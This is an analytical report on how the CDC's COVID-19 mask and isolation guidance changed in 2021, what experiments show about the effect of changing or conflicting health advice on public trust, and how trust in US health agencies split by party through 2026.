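Langer Research's *SEAN COVID-19 Survey Summary* (2021) found that 96 percent of people had heard about the new mask guidelines for vaccinated people. Of those, 69 percent called the guidelines clear, though only 19 percent called them very clear. In a KFF survey, 54 percent said the guidance was clear and easy to follow, and 43 percent called it confusing and hard to follow. The answers may differ because the guidance was easier to understand than to apply in a shop full of strangers.

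Some commentators thought the CDC wanted to reward people for getting vaccinated. Walensky said at the briefing that this was not the purpose. The guidance would also have been a weak incentive: in the KFF survey, 85 percent of unvaccinated people said it made no difference to their enthusiasm for vaccination, 10 percent said it made them more likely to get the shot, and 4 percent said less likely.

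### Provincetown and the July reversal

On July 27 the CDC recommended that vaccinated people again wear masks in indoor public places in areas with substantial or high transmission, which included most US counties. The CDC based the change partly on an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, according to NY1's *CDC says pivotal discovery found in Mass. COVID outbreak* (2021).

Brown, Vostok and colleagues described the outbreak for the CDC in *Outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 Infections, Including COVID-19 Vaccine Breakthrough Infections* (2021). Thousands of tourists came to crowded events in Provincetown between July 3 and 17. By July 26 the state had identified 469 cases among Massachusetts residents who had been there, of whom 346, or 74 percent, were fully vaccinated. Delta accounted for nearly all the sequenced samples. Five people were hospitalized, four of them vaccinated, and nobody died.

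The 74 percent did not show that the vaccines had failed, because the share of cases who are vaccinated depends on how many of the people exposed were vaccinated. If everyone in town had been vaccinated, 100 percent of cases would have been among vaccinated people, however well the vaccine worked. Many people nevertheless took the figure as evidence of failure. Kevin Kavanagh, a physician quoted by Infection Control Today, said the vaccine appeared to have had "little efficacy" against infection or symptoms in the outbreak.

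To measure protection, researchers need the infection rate in each group:

effectiveness = 1 − (infection rate among vaccinated people ÷ infection rate among unvaccinated people)

Nobody knew how many people in each group had been exposed. The table shows what the same 469 cases would imply under four assumptions. The total number exposed is assumed to be 10,000, which affects the rates but not the last column. The 123 people not recorded as fully vaccinated are counted as unvaccinated.

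| Share of exposed people who were vaccinated | Infections per 1,000 vaccinated | Infections per 1,000 unvaccinated | Implied effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 50 | 40 | −26% |
| 80% | 43 | 62 | 30% |
| 90% | 38 | 123 | 69% |
| 95% | 36 | 246 | 85% |

The first row uses the vaccination rate of eligible Massachusetts residents, which Brown and colleagues reported next to the case figures. Using that rate would imply that the vaccine made infection more likely, which is implausible. More likely, the crowd was more vaccinated than the state as a whole, or vaccinated people were more likely to get tested. Brown and colleagues warned that their data were "insufficient to draw conclusions about the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines". That warning appeared in the discussion, while the 74 percent figure appeared in the summary and in headlines.

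The CDC changed its advice because of a different result, the samples' cycle thresholds. A cycle threshold is the number of copying rounds a test needs to detect the virus, and samples with more virus need fewer rounds. The median was 22.8 for vaccinated people and 21.5 for the others, so both groups seemed to carry similar amounts of virus. In May the CDC had argued that infected vaccinated people carried less virus and were less likely to spread it, and the new data undermined that argument for Delta.

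Cycle thresholds are only a rough guide to contagiousness, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged. The comparison also covered only infected people. Vaccinated people could still spread less virus overall if fewer of them caught it, even if those who did were as contagious as infected unvaccinated people.

The July advice was a reasonable precaution. It was also easier to apply than the May advice, because everyone in the affected areas was supposed to wear a mask, so nobody had to check vaccination status. Because the advice was tied to local transmission, governors could tighten or relax their rules without waiting for another national announcement.

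But the CDC again announced its advice before publishing the evidence. The Provincetown report came out on July 30, three days later. *CDC yet to release COVID data behind mask reversal* (2021), a news summary on AllSides, reported that the missing data made some local officials reluctant to follow the advice. Schools in Texas and Iowa that wanted to follow it faced state bans on mask mandates, issued in May. The UFCW had criticized the May advice as confusing. In *CDC mask change not enough to stop COVID Delta surge*, it called the July advice a critical step but wanted a national mask order.

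Walensky had given the public some forewarning that the advice could change as evidence came in. At the May briefing she said that if things got worse, "there is always a chance we may need to make change to these recommendations". Experiments have tested whether such forewarning protects trust when advice does change. Walensky's was one sentence in a long briefing, and by the end of the afternoon the more prominent message was the President's, that people should get vaccinated or wear a mask until they did. Matthew Seeger, a risk communication researcher who had helped write some of the CDC's guidance on communication, told BuzzFeed News that officials have to prepare the public before they change their advice, as well as explain the change afterward.

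### December 27: five days and no test

The Omicron variant spread through the United States in December 2021 and made so many workers ill at once that airlines canceled thousands of flights over Christmas. On December 21, Delta Air Lines' chief executive and two medical advisers wrote to Walensky, asking the CDC to cut isolation from ten days to five for fully vaccinated people who caught the virus, with a test to end isolation. The airlines' trade association made a similar request two days later. The main flight attendants' union asked the CDC to keep the ten-day period.

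On December 27 the CDC cut isolation to five days for the general public, followed by five days of wearing a mask around others. CDC (2021) gave the timing of infection as its main reason, stating that most spread happens in the one or two days before symptoms begin and the two or three days after. Walensky said the change would also let people "safely continue their daily lives". In interviews that week, she and Anthony Fauci were more direct about staffing and behavior. Fauci talked about getting people back to their jobs, and Walensky told CNN that the decision had a lot to do with "what we thought people would be able to tolerate".

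The flight attendants' union found it less than reassuring that the new five-day isolation period matched the one companies had asked for. The order of events makes it reasonable to suspect that the airlines had some influence. But the CDC went further than they had asked, by including unvaccinated people and not requiring a test.

| Date | Who set or proposed it | Who it covered | Shortest isolation | Test to end it |
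|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2021 | Delta Air Lines, request | Fully vaccinated people | 5 days | Yes |
| December 22, 2021 | UK government, for England | Anyone infected | 7 days | Negative rapid tests on days 6 and 7 |
| December 23, 2021 | CDC | Health workers without symptoms | 7 days, less in staff shortages | Negative test |
| December 27, 2021 | CDC | General public | 5 days, then 5 days in a mask | None |
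| January 4, 2022 | CDC, clarified | General public | 5 days, then 5 days in a mask | Optional; if positive, stay home through day 10 |
| January 17, 2022 | UK government, for England | Anyone infected | 5 full days | Negative rapid tests on days 5 and 6 |

Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare union, AMA decry revised CDC isolation guidance* describes the CDC's separate rule for health workers. That rule also had critics, although two societies of infection specialists supported it as a way to keep hospitals staffed, according to HealthDay's *CDC Reduces Recommended Isolation Time for People With COVID-19*. Under the two CDC recommendations, a nurse who felt well normally needed seven days and a negative test before returning to work, while an office worker infected on the same day could return after five days without a test.

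### Was five days long enough?

On January 5, the American Medical Association (AMA) criticized the new advice and called for a negative test before anyone ended isolation. It pointed out that, by the CDC's own explanation, about 31 percent of people were still infectious five days after a positive test. That figure came from UK modeling, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA pans CDC's confusing COVID-19 isolation guidance, calls for negative test requirement*. With more than a million cases reported on January 3, the AMA warned that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people could return to work or school while infectious.

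Later studies that tried to grow virus from patients' samples mostly found higher figures. In an Imperial College London study published in August 2022, researchers sampled people daily from around the time they were infected. About two-thirds were still shedding live virus five days after their symptoms began, and about a quarter were at seven days. The study was small, and its participants were infected before Omicron. In a CDC study in southwestern Alaska in early 2022, 54 percent of infected people who took a rapid test between days five and nine were still positive. A positive rapid test suggests that someone may be contagious but doesn't prove it.

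People who are still infectious on day six are usually less contagious than they were on day two, so the 31 percent who are still infectious probably account for less than 31 percent of the spread. A shorter period can also prevent more infections if more people complete it. Walensky said that less than a third of people isolated when they should. If the first five days account for four-fifths of the spread that isolation could prevent, a five-day rule prevents as much spread as a ten-day rule when a quarter more people follow it, for example 40 percent instead of 32. It is much harder to establish whether the December change had that effect than to establish how the earlier change affected mask wearing, because people isolate at home, where researchers can't count them.

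Dropping the test is harder to defend than shortening the period. The UK's health security agency estimated that seven days with two negative tests protected others nearly as well as ten days without tests. In England, however, isolation was a legal duty and the government gave out free rapid tests, while American pharmacies were running out of them. But Walensky explained the omission by saying that nobody knew how well rapid tests predicted contagiousness late in an infection, though four days earlier the CDC had recommended a negative test for health workers. The AMA replied that a shortage did not justify leaving the test out. California adopted the five days on December 30 but asked for a negative test, so Californians received conflicting advice from their state and the CDC.

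### Three versions in nine days

The CDC's announcement of five-day isolation was worse than the advice itself because it was inconsistent. In the opening sentence of its December 27 statement, the CDC limited the shorter isolation to people who were "asymptomatic", but it later said people could leave home after five days if they had no symptoms or their symptoms were "resolving". Someone with a fading cough could therefore stay home or go to work and be following the CDC's guidance either way. NPR's report, which Connecticut Public (2021) carried, mentioned only people without symptoms.

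By December 29 the CDC had rewritten the opening to include people whose symptoms were improving and who had been without fever for 24 hours. It also added that the advice did not apply to health workers or override state and local rules. The revised statement, in a copy kept by an Arizona school district, was still dated December 27. The CDC did not mark the changes, so an employer who had printed the first version could not easily tell that it was out of date.

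On January 4 the CDC clarified the advice again. It did not recommend a test to end isolation, as Reuters' *U.S. doctors group calls out CDC for 'confusing' isolation guidance* (2022) reported, but told people who wanted to take one how to use the result. It also listed things to avoid for the full ten days, including travel and eating in restaurants, according to AMA's *Why the nation needs clear advice on COVID-19 isolation*. A waiter could return to work in a mask on day six but couldn't eat there as a customer until day eleven. The public needed an explanation for this difference, which was that people take off their masks to eat.

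The staffing problem was real, and the CDC could have said openly that it was accepting some extra spread to keep hospitals, airlines and shops running. It could have published the 31 percent figure with the new advice and let people and employers judge the risk. Instead, it first described the change as a matter of science, which invited critics to check it against the evidence. That evidence supported a shorter isolation period better than it supported ending isolation without a test.

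### The CDC's review and the current advice

In April 2022 Walensky commissioned a review of the agency, led by a senior official from another part of the health department, who interviewed about 120 people inside and outside the CDC. She presented the results in August and said that "in our big moment, our performance did not reliably meet expectations". The review recommended that the CDC release data faster, turn its science into practical, easily understood advice, and give communication a higher priority. All three recommendations apply to the 2021 changes, when evidence arrived after the advice and the agency needed several attempts to explain the advice. But the published findings covered the agency in general and did not assess what should have happened in individual decisions, so they are less useful as evidence about what went wrong in May or December.

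The five-day recommendation lasted until March 1, 2024, when the CDC replaced it with a single set of advice for COVID-19, flu and other respiratory viruses. It advised people to stay home until their symptoms had been improving and they had had no fever for at least 24 hours without fever-reducing medicine. For the next five days, they were to take extra precautions, such as wearing a mask or keeping their distance. The advice set no minimum number of days at home and required no test. The CDC explained that far fewer people were becoming seriously ill and that most people with a cough don't know which virus they have. Oregon had already dropped the five days in May 2023, and California in January 2024.

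## What conflicting and changing advice does to belief and behavior

The events of 2020 and 2021 can't show by themselves how conflicting or changing advice affected people, because the virus, the politics and the rules were also changing. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect with experiments that randomly assign people different messages, and with surveys and interviews. Most of this work measures what people say they believe or intend to do.

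### What a reasonable listener would conclude

A small calculation shows why disagreement matters even to someone who respects both sources. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the studies below.

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that masks slow the spread of a virus and that they don't. A health body that is right 80 percent of the time then announces that they do. If masks work, the body had an 80 percent chance of announcing this, and if they don't, a 20 percent chance of announcing it by mistake. The announcement is therefore four times as likely if masks work, and the listener's odds should rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The general rule is:

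new odds = old odds × (chance of the announcement if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

If a second, equally reliable body independently reaches the same conclusion, the odds go up fourfold again, to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If it reaches the opposite conclusion, the odds fall back to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. The table repeats the calculation for a skeptic and a believer.

| Belief that masks work, before any advice | One body says they do | Two independent bodies say they do | Two bodies disagree |
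|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 98% | 80% |

Conflicting advice cancels out, so people keep believing what they believed before. A skeptic and a believer who start 60 points apart move to within 18 points of each other when two bodies give the same advice, but stay 60 points apart when the bodies disagree.

Conflicting advice from two bodies cancels out exactly only if the listener thinks they are equally reliable. If a listener starts at 50 percent and thinks the first body is right 80 percent of the time and the dissenting body 60 percent, they end up about 73 percent confident in the first body's advice. Conflict is also weak evidence of incompetence, because two independent bodies that are each right 80 percent of the time will disagree on 32 percent of yes-or-no questions.

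Changed advice should affect belief differently from conflicting advice. If a body reverses its advice because it has better evidence, the new advice replaces the old, and a listener who started at 50 percent confidence should end near 80. But someone who hears the old and new advice as two opinions of equal weight will end up back at 50.

### Reminding people that officials changed their position

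For *When guidance changes*, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey ran an online experiment with about 1,900 US respondents in early April 2020. Some respondents first read examples of President Trump playing down the virus, while others read neutral statements, for example that the virus had affected American life. Both groups also read his later statements acknowledging the danger. Everyone then saw the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths and could revise their own estimate.

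Respondents who had read the President's earlier remarks were less likely to revise their estimates after seeing the CDC's projection, and they reported less trust in the government. Respondents' pay depended partly on their answers, which gave them a reason to report what they really believed.

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, point out that this result could mean the President's inconsistency put people off, or only that the reminder showed them he had been wrong about the size of the threat. The result may also be specific to Trump. In an experiment described in *How Bad is it?*, reminding people of his earlier policy decisions had no detectable effect overall and, if anything, rallied his followers around his account.

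Gretton and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada instead tested the effect of changes in health officials' advice. In October 2020 they recruited 300 people, 190 in Canada and 110 in the United States, through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read four short passages, on masks, distancing, children, and spread by people without symptoms. One group read that the advice or evidence had stayed the same, and the other that it had changed.

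The researchers had one group of Americans read that officials had advised wearing masks "months ago" and still did. The other group read that officials had advised against masks "months ago" and now recommended them. Both passages were true in October 2020, because the CDC had given each piece of advice earlier that year.

Participants who read about changes rated public health authorities' expertise 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, and scientists' expertise 0.44 points lower. They also rated scientists 0.36 points less trustworthy and health authorities 0.31 points less trustworthy, though the latter difference was just short of statistical significance.

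The effects on what people planned to do were mixed. Intentions to get vaccinated did not change, perhaps because more than 80 percent of participants already planned to. In Canada, people who read about changes were less willing to download a contact tracing app (2.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.16 for the other group), but Americans showed no such difference. The app analysis included only 222 participants because the researchers left out people who already had the app or couldn't install it.

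Every participant read about either change or consistency, so it is unclear whether the reminder of change lowered the ratings or the reminder of consistency raised them. The changes were also all toward more caution. People may react differently to changes toward less caution, such as those the CDC made in May and December 2021.

Advisers don't always lose credibility when they change their advice. *Shifting medical guidelines* (Lyons, Merola and Reifler, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,263 people in the UK, where the standard advice was to finish every course of antibiotics. Participants who read the reversed advice, to stop when they felt better, moved their beliefs toward it, and their ratings of doctors and medical experts did not fall. They behaved like the listener in the illustration who treats new advice as a replacement. Antibiotic use was not a political issue, which may explain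 the difference from COVID-19.

People can also follow changed advice while trusting the adviser less. On November 19, 2025, the CDC dropped its statement that there is no link between vaccines and autism and replaced it with text claiming that studies had not ruled one out, although large studies had found none. European researchers tested the effect in an online experiment with more than 2,900 US adults, according to Nautilus, a science magazine. *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines*, in The Microbiologist, reports that participants who read the uncertain wording thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to vaccinate and trusted the CDC less. The harm probably came from the content of the new advice as well as from the change.

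### Forewarning

In November and December 2020, Gretton and colleagues tested whether forewarning could prevent the loss of trust. They recruited 1,399 Americans in two rounds and had some of them first read a 98-word message. It explained that better evidence may replace today's best evidence, so officials who follow the science will have to change their recommendations. It also asked readers to imagine being a public health authority. All participants then read passages in which advice had either changed or stayed the same.

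| Average answer | No forewarning, advice unchanged | No forewarning, advice changed | Forewarning, advice unchanged | Forewarning, advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise of health authorities (out of 7) | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness of health authorities (out of 7) | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to get vaccinated (out of 5) | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Among people who had not been forewarned, reading about changed advice lowered both ratings of health authorities by nearly 0.4 points. This was a modest drop, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Among people who had been forewarned, the ratings were nearly the same whether or not the advice had changed.

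Forewarning closed the gap in ratings between changed and unchanged advice partly by lowering ratings when the advice had not changed. Among participants told that advice had stayed the same, those who had read the forewarning rated officials' expertise at 5.01, compared with 5.30 among those who had not. They also reported fewer protective behaviors. Officials who warn of changes that never come may therefore seem less expert and see fewer people take precautions.

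The vaccination result is the weakest of the three. The researchers labeled it exploratory, and it narrowly lost statistical significance when they adjusted for differences between participants.

Participants already accepted that advice has to change. Without forewarning, they rated changes in COVID-19 recommendations 5.70 out of 7 for being reasonable and acceptable, and forewarning raised this only to 5.89. The forewarning probably reminded them of a principle they already held, just before they judged officials who had acted on it. In the illustration, this corresponds to being told to treat the new advice as a replacement, not a second opinion.

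It is uncertain how well forewarning would work outside an experiment. Researchers presented the message as a reading comprehension task and measured its effect in the same session. Gretton and colleagues note that people might dismiss the message as an excuse if it came from the official changing the advice, so they suggest that one person give the forewarning and another announce the change. They also think forewarning can help when the public already knows about a change, since most of their participants did.

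*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review by Gretton and Mastroianni, describes a related approach in which officials admit uncertainty in the original advice. In one experiment, people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had claimed. Their trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less if the earlier message had included some uncertainty. In a Spanish experiment, however, participants trusted the health ministry less when it expressed uncertainty about a new flu, even if the same message explained that uncertainty was normal. The review found no research on what happens when officials admit uncertainty repeatedly, as they would have to in a long emergency. Gretton had a stake in the subject, having led the forewarning experiments, and both reviewers worked for the Canadian government.

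Forewarning could also be more specific. *From perception to action in public health emergencies*, which proposes a framework for health communication, advises officials to state what new evidence would trigger a revision and what people should do if it appears. The CDC came close to this in July 2021, when it tied its indoor mask advice to local transmission. The paper's recommendation is sensible because it lets people check whether a change followed the stated rule, but the paper does not test it.

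Officials can honestly use a message like the one in the experiment only if their advice follows the evidence. Forewarning people before the CDC changed its testing guidance in August 2020 might have led them to accept a change they were right to doubt.

### When bodies disagree with each other

Most of these experiments had a single source change its position, but the evidence suggests that disagreement between sources does more damage. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people read mixed messages about whether red meat causes cancer. Their trust in scientists fell more when researchers or findings contradicted each other than when one source changed its guidance.

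Experts can lose less credibility by agreeing that a question is unsettled than by contradicting each other. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, reports that sources seem less credible when half the experts assert a link between aluminum and Alzheimer's disease and the other half deny it than when all of them agree that the link is uncertain. If this finding applies to masks, the CDC and the WHO might have lost less trust in the spring of 2020 by jointly stating what was still unknown, even if each had kept its own recommendation.

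In 2022, the National Cancer Institute's Health Information National Trends Survey asked 5,842 US adults how often experts' health recommendations seem to conflict and how often they seem to change. Among people who saw frequent conflict, 61 percent had high trust in government health agencies, compared with 82 percent of people who rarely saw it. The gap for change was smaller, at 68 percent compared with 76 percent. In a statistical model that included both perceptions, people who rarely saw conflict had nearly three times the odds of high trust, while the perception of change had no measurable association with trust. Trust in doctors was near 95 percent whether or not people saw frequent changes.

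But the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show which came first. People who already distrust the government may notice more contradictions in what it tells them. Also, the trust question was about cancer information, and answers about COVID-19 might have been different.

People may care less about which body gives the advice. In *Effect of international organizations' direct engagement with the public*, Kim, Woo and Yang (2026) showed 2,865 US adults four WHO statements correcting common myths about COVID-19. The experiment ran in April 2022, during the Omicron period. Some participants read that the guidance came from "public health officials" and others that it came from the WHO. In the WHO group, some also read that the organization employs more than 8,000 experts, and others that critics thought it too deferential to China.

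The source of the guidance made no significant difference to how much people trusted it or intended to follow it, with one exception. Political independents who read that it came from WHO experts trusted it more than independents who thought it came from public health officials. Kim and colleagues had not registered this prediction in advance, and they call the result suggestive.

The experiment can't show what happens when the WHO and national officials disagree, because every participant read the same advice. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that comes closer, in which Americans' support for closing borders fell when they learned that the WHO advised against it. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025) argue that the public often doesn't hear that its government is ignoring such advice unless the opposition points it out. In their experiments in the United States and the UK, opposition criticism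 of a travel ban that went against WHO guidance could reduce support for the ban, but only to a limited extent. These studies measured support for a policy, not whether people obeyed it.

### What a joint statement adds

Two bodies can avoid conflicting advice by issuing a joint statement, but it may give the public less evidence than two separate statements would. Suppose the two bodies from the illustration, each right 80 percent of the time, issue a joint statement only when both have separately reached the same conclusion. A listener who was 50 percent confident in that conclusion should become 94 percent confident. If one body wrote the statement and the other signed it without checking, the listener should become 80 percent confident, as after hearing one body alone. A listener who thought these two procedures equally likely before hearing the statement should become 86 percent confident.

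The two bodies might also commit to speaking only jointly and settling disagreements in private. If each wins half of the arguments, their joint statement will be right in the 64 percent of cases where both were right and in half of the 32 percent where they disagreed. That makes 80 percent, the same as for either body's own advice.

People who hear separate statements will also be right 80 percent of the time if they follow the advice when the bodies agree and toss a coin when they don't. But they will know which answers are doubtful. A joint statement removes that information but gives everyone the same instruction, which is valuable when a measure works only if most people follow it.

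People see a joint statement as one opinion or two depending on what they know about how officials produced it. If the public had believed Brett Giroir's claim that the Task Force's doctors had all signed off on the August 2020 testing guidance, it would have mistaken a disputed compromise for independent agreement.

People who distrust scientists may also take agreement as a bad sign. Gretton and Mastroianni report a study in which greater consensus among experts raised support for a policy among people who trusted scientists and lowered it among those who didn't, possibly because the agreement looked to them like collusion. They recommend presenting a united front only when the agreement is genuine. Publishing each body's own assessment next to the joint statement would help readers check whether the agreement is genuine.

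### What people noticed, and what they did

Unlike participants in an experiment, who are shown the message, the public first has to notice a conflict or change in advice, and in the spring of 2020 most Americans apparently did. In *Public perceptions of conflicting information surrounding COVID-19*, Nagler, Vogel and colleagues (2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,007 adults from April 23 to 27, three weeks after the CDC reversed its mask advice. Nearly 75 percent said they had recently heard conflicting information about COVID-19 from health experts, politicians or others. They saw more disagreement among politicians than among health experts.

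The share may be somewhat too high because the general question came after 20 questions about disagreement on particular topics, such as masks, school closures and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The researchers chose this order to avoid influencing the answers on those topics, but it may have put disagreement on people's minds before the general question. The survey also measured what people thought they had heard, and it can't show that hearing it changed what they did.

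People notice some changes much more than others. Nearly everyone had heard of the CDC's May 2021 mask advice within weeks. But when the agency later changed its COVID-19 vaccine guidance, 44 percent of US adults knew nothing about it, according to a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 people described in TechTarget's *Does CDC COVID vaccine guidance sway patient decision-making?* An experiment that shows every participant a change will overstate the effect of changes that few people hear about.

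The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the experiments above followed participants to see whether they wore a mask, got a vaccine or stayed home. Gretton and colleagues acknowledge that vaccination intentions don't always match behavior. Better evidence on behavior comes from the rise in reported mask wearing after the CDC's April 2020 recommendation and from the observers who counted masks in Indianapolis in 2021. Those studies measured responses to new advice but did not separate out the effect of conflicting advice.

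Fridman, Lucas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,243 US adults from April 10 to 14, 2020, for *Association Between Public Knowledge About COVID-19, Trust in Information Sources*. People who trusted government sources were more likely to report keeping their distance from others, and people who trusted Facebook or Twitter were less likely to. About 70 percent of respondents trusted the CDC and the FDA, 59 percent the WHO and 46 percent the White House.

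The survey can't show that trust caused the distancing. Nearly 80 percent of respondents were under a stay-at-home order, so some were complying with a law. People who had already decided to stay home may also have come to trust the agencies that told them to. The survey counted people as distancing only if they reported no close contact in the past week with anyone outside their household.

A study from later in the pandemic found a much less consistent link. Gill, Thorpe and colleagues (2026), in *Association between trusted sources of information and COVID-19 protective behaviors*, surveyed about 600 younger and older residents of New York City public housing between June 2022 and September 2023. They asked participants whom they trusted on COVID-19, then asked weekly for five weeks about their use of masks and home tests. Older adults who trusted the federal government were 34 percent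 more likely to have worn a mask in restaurants, coffee shops or clubs. Younger adults who trusted it were no more likely to wear one in any setting. Trust in a faith leader had the strongest links with protective behavior. Younger adults who trusted a faith leader were nearly twice as likely to have worn a mask at a large social event.

The study found no link between trust in doctors and mask use or testing in either age group, but it had little chance of finding one because about 95 percent of participants trusted their doctors, leaving only about 30 who did not. The study also made 112 comparisons of sources, behaviors and age groups, and about six of those would look significant by chance alone. Community groups recruited the participants for a study about COVID-19 testing, so they were probably more careful than their neighbors.

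For *A qualitative study examining young peoples’ perceptions and adherence*, Breslin, Galvin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people aged 18 to 24 in Ireland in June 2021, just after a lockdown of several months. All of them said they wore masks indoors, washed their hands and kept their distance. They followed more demanding measures less consistently, and they blamed this partly on rules that kept changing and agencies that contradicted one another. Some broke the rules by accident because they misunderstood them, and some felt justified in breaking them.

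Participants also complained that they learned of new rules from leaks before any announcement, and that Ireland's advice differed from other countries'. One compared the few hundred spectators allowed at Irish hurling matches with the tens of thousands at Wembley Stadium in London. Another wanted the government and its expert advisory team to hold joint press conferences, or at least "agree on one thing" before making a statement.

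Twelve students and recent students can't represent young people in Ireland, and their explanations may be partly excuses. After months of lockdown, someone who wanted to see friends had good reasons to go out whatever officials said, and contradictory advice made that easier to justify. This fits the illustration, in which conflicting advice leaves people with the views they already had, but we can't tell from the interviews whether clearer advice would have kept anyone at home.

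## How trust in US health agencies split by party

Before the pandemic, Republicans rated the CDC slightly higher than Americans overall did. In 2019, 70 percent of Republicans said it was doing an excellent or good job, compared with 64 percent of all adults. By 2021, only 16 percent of Republicans said so. Democrats' ratings held up until President Trump returned to office in 2025, then fell sharply too. In the experiments on changed advice, reading about a reversal lowered ratings of health officials by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, so changed advice alone is unlikely to explain either drop.

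### Ratings of the CDC since 2003

The polling firm Gallup has the longest series. Since 2003 it has asked Americans whether federal agencies are doing an excellent, good, only fair or poor job. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) charts the results for the CDC. The share rating it excellent or good was 66 percent in 2003, dropped to 50 percent in 2014, the year of the Ebola outbreak, and was back at 66 percent in 2017. It fell to 40 percent in 2021, barely moved until 2024, and then fell to 31 percent in 2025 and 26 percent in September 2026, the lowest on record.

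| Year | President | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Trump | 70% | about 58% (estimate) | 64% |
| 2021 | Biden | 16% | about 64% (estimate) | 40% |
| 2024 | Biden | 19% | 65% | 40% |
| 2025 | Trump | 29% | 34% | 31% |
| 2026 | Trump | 32% | 20% | 26% |

Each party group includes independents who lean toward that party. The two estimates assume the groups are the same size. That assumption gives 61 percent for Democrats in 2024, four points below Gallup's actual figure, so the estimates are rough. They still make it unlikely that Democrats' ratings fell much between 2019 and 2021.

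Gallup asked only about 600 people the CDC question in 2026, so the margin of error for each party is around seven points. The Republican rise from 29 to 32 percent could be due to chance, but the 14-point fall among Democrats probably isn't.

In March 2020, 85 percent of the public and 90 percent of Republicans had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in the CDC to provide reliable information, according to *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* by KFF, a health policy research group. By September 2023, only 40 percent of Republicans did, while 88 percent of Democrats still trusted the agency. KFF's 2020 question was about the coronavirus and its later ones were about vaccines, so part of the Republican drop may reflect doubts about vaccines. Gallup kept its wording the same and found an equally steep fall.

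Other surveys missed the collapse in Republican trust because they began after the pandemic started. Harvard's school of public health has asked since 2022 whether people trust the CDC's recommendations "to improve health in general", and between 74 and 78 percent said they did in every poll until spring 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania began its series in April 2021, and it also looks flat for years.

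Trust in the FDA followed a similar course. In KFF's polls, Democrats' trust in the agency's vaccine information fell from 86 to 67 percent between September 2023 and April 2025, while Republicans' trust rose from 42 to 52 percent, according to WYDaily (2025). The FDA's rating in Gallup's polls fell from 34 percent in 2024 to 25 percent in 2026.

### Which party trusts the CDC more in 2026?

Four surveys from 2026 that give results by party disagree on the answer.

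| Survey | What it counts | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, January | Trust in the CDC for reliable vaccine information | 43% | 55% | 47% |
| Harvard, March–April | Trust in the CDC's health recommendations | 67% | 34% | 50% |
| Gallup, September | CDC doing an excellent or good job | 32% | 20% | 26% |
| Pew, September–October | Favorable view of the CDC | 41% | 54% | 47% |

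The overall levels in the Gallup and Annenberg polls differ partly because the polls offer different answer choices. Gallup counts "only fair" as a poor mark, while Annenberg counts "somewhat confident" as a good one. In September 2024, 40 percent of Gallup's respondents rated the CDC excellent or good and another 27 percent chose "only fair" (Gallup, 2024). Together that is 67 percent, close to the 72 percent who expressed confidence in Annenberg's poll that month.

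The party order seems to flip because some questions make people think of an agency's current leaders and others of the agency itself. The answer scale doesn't explain the flip. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans had a favorable view of the Department of Health and Human Services, which Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs, but only 41 percent had a favorable view of the CDC, which is part of it. Among Democrats, 37 percent viewed the department favorably and 54 percent the CDC. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) found that the public has significantly more confidence in career scientists at the health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. A question about how well the CDC is doing its job, or whether to trust its latest recommendations, probably makes people think of the leaders.

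KFF's result fits this less well, since a question about vaccine information should also remind people of Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines. But vaccines are the subject Republicans are most skeptical about. In the same poll, 28 percent of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children, compared with 79 percent of Democrats.

In all three series with earlier figures by party, though, trust fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans. Democrats' trust fell by 33 points in KFF's polls between 2023 and 2026, while Republicans' rose by 3. In Gallup's polls, Democrats' trust fell by 45 points between 2024 and 2026 and Republicans' rose by 13. In Harvard's, Democrats' trust fell by 58 points in a single year and Republicans' rose by 4.

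Confidence in individual officials also depends on party. In September 2025, almost three years after Anthony Fauci left government, 57 percent of the public had confidence in him, 20 points more than in Health Secretary Kennedy, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Democrats supported Fauci more strongly than Republicans supported Kennedy. By January 2026, 44 percent of adults approved of Kennedy's performance and 55 percent disapproved, according to KFF (2026).

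### Why Republicans lost trust first

Contradictory advice is one of several explanations that researchers and officials have offered for the collapse of trust among Republicans. In the survey *Perceptions of adult Arkansans regarding trusted sources of information*, one participant found it hard to trust anything because of "the political skew and constant changing of information". But Democrats heard the same reversals on masks and testing, and their trust hardly changed. Contradictory advice could have damaged Republicans' trust so much only if something else had already made them less willing to excuse the CDC.

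Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, gave Scientific American another explanation, that trust in public health was already falling before the second Trump administration. That is true of Republicans, but Gallup's figures show no long decline before COVID-19, only a dip in 2014. It also doesn't explain the decline among Democrats, most of whom trusted the CDC until 2025.

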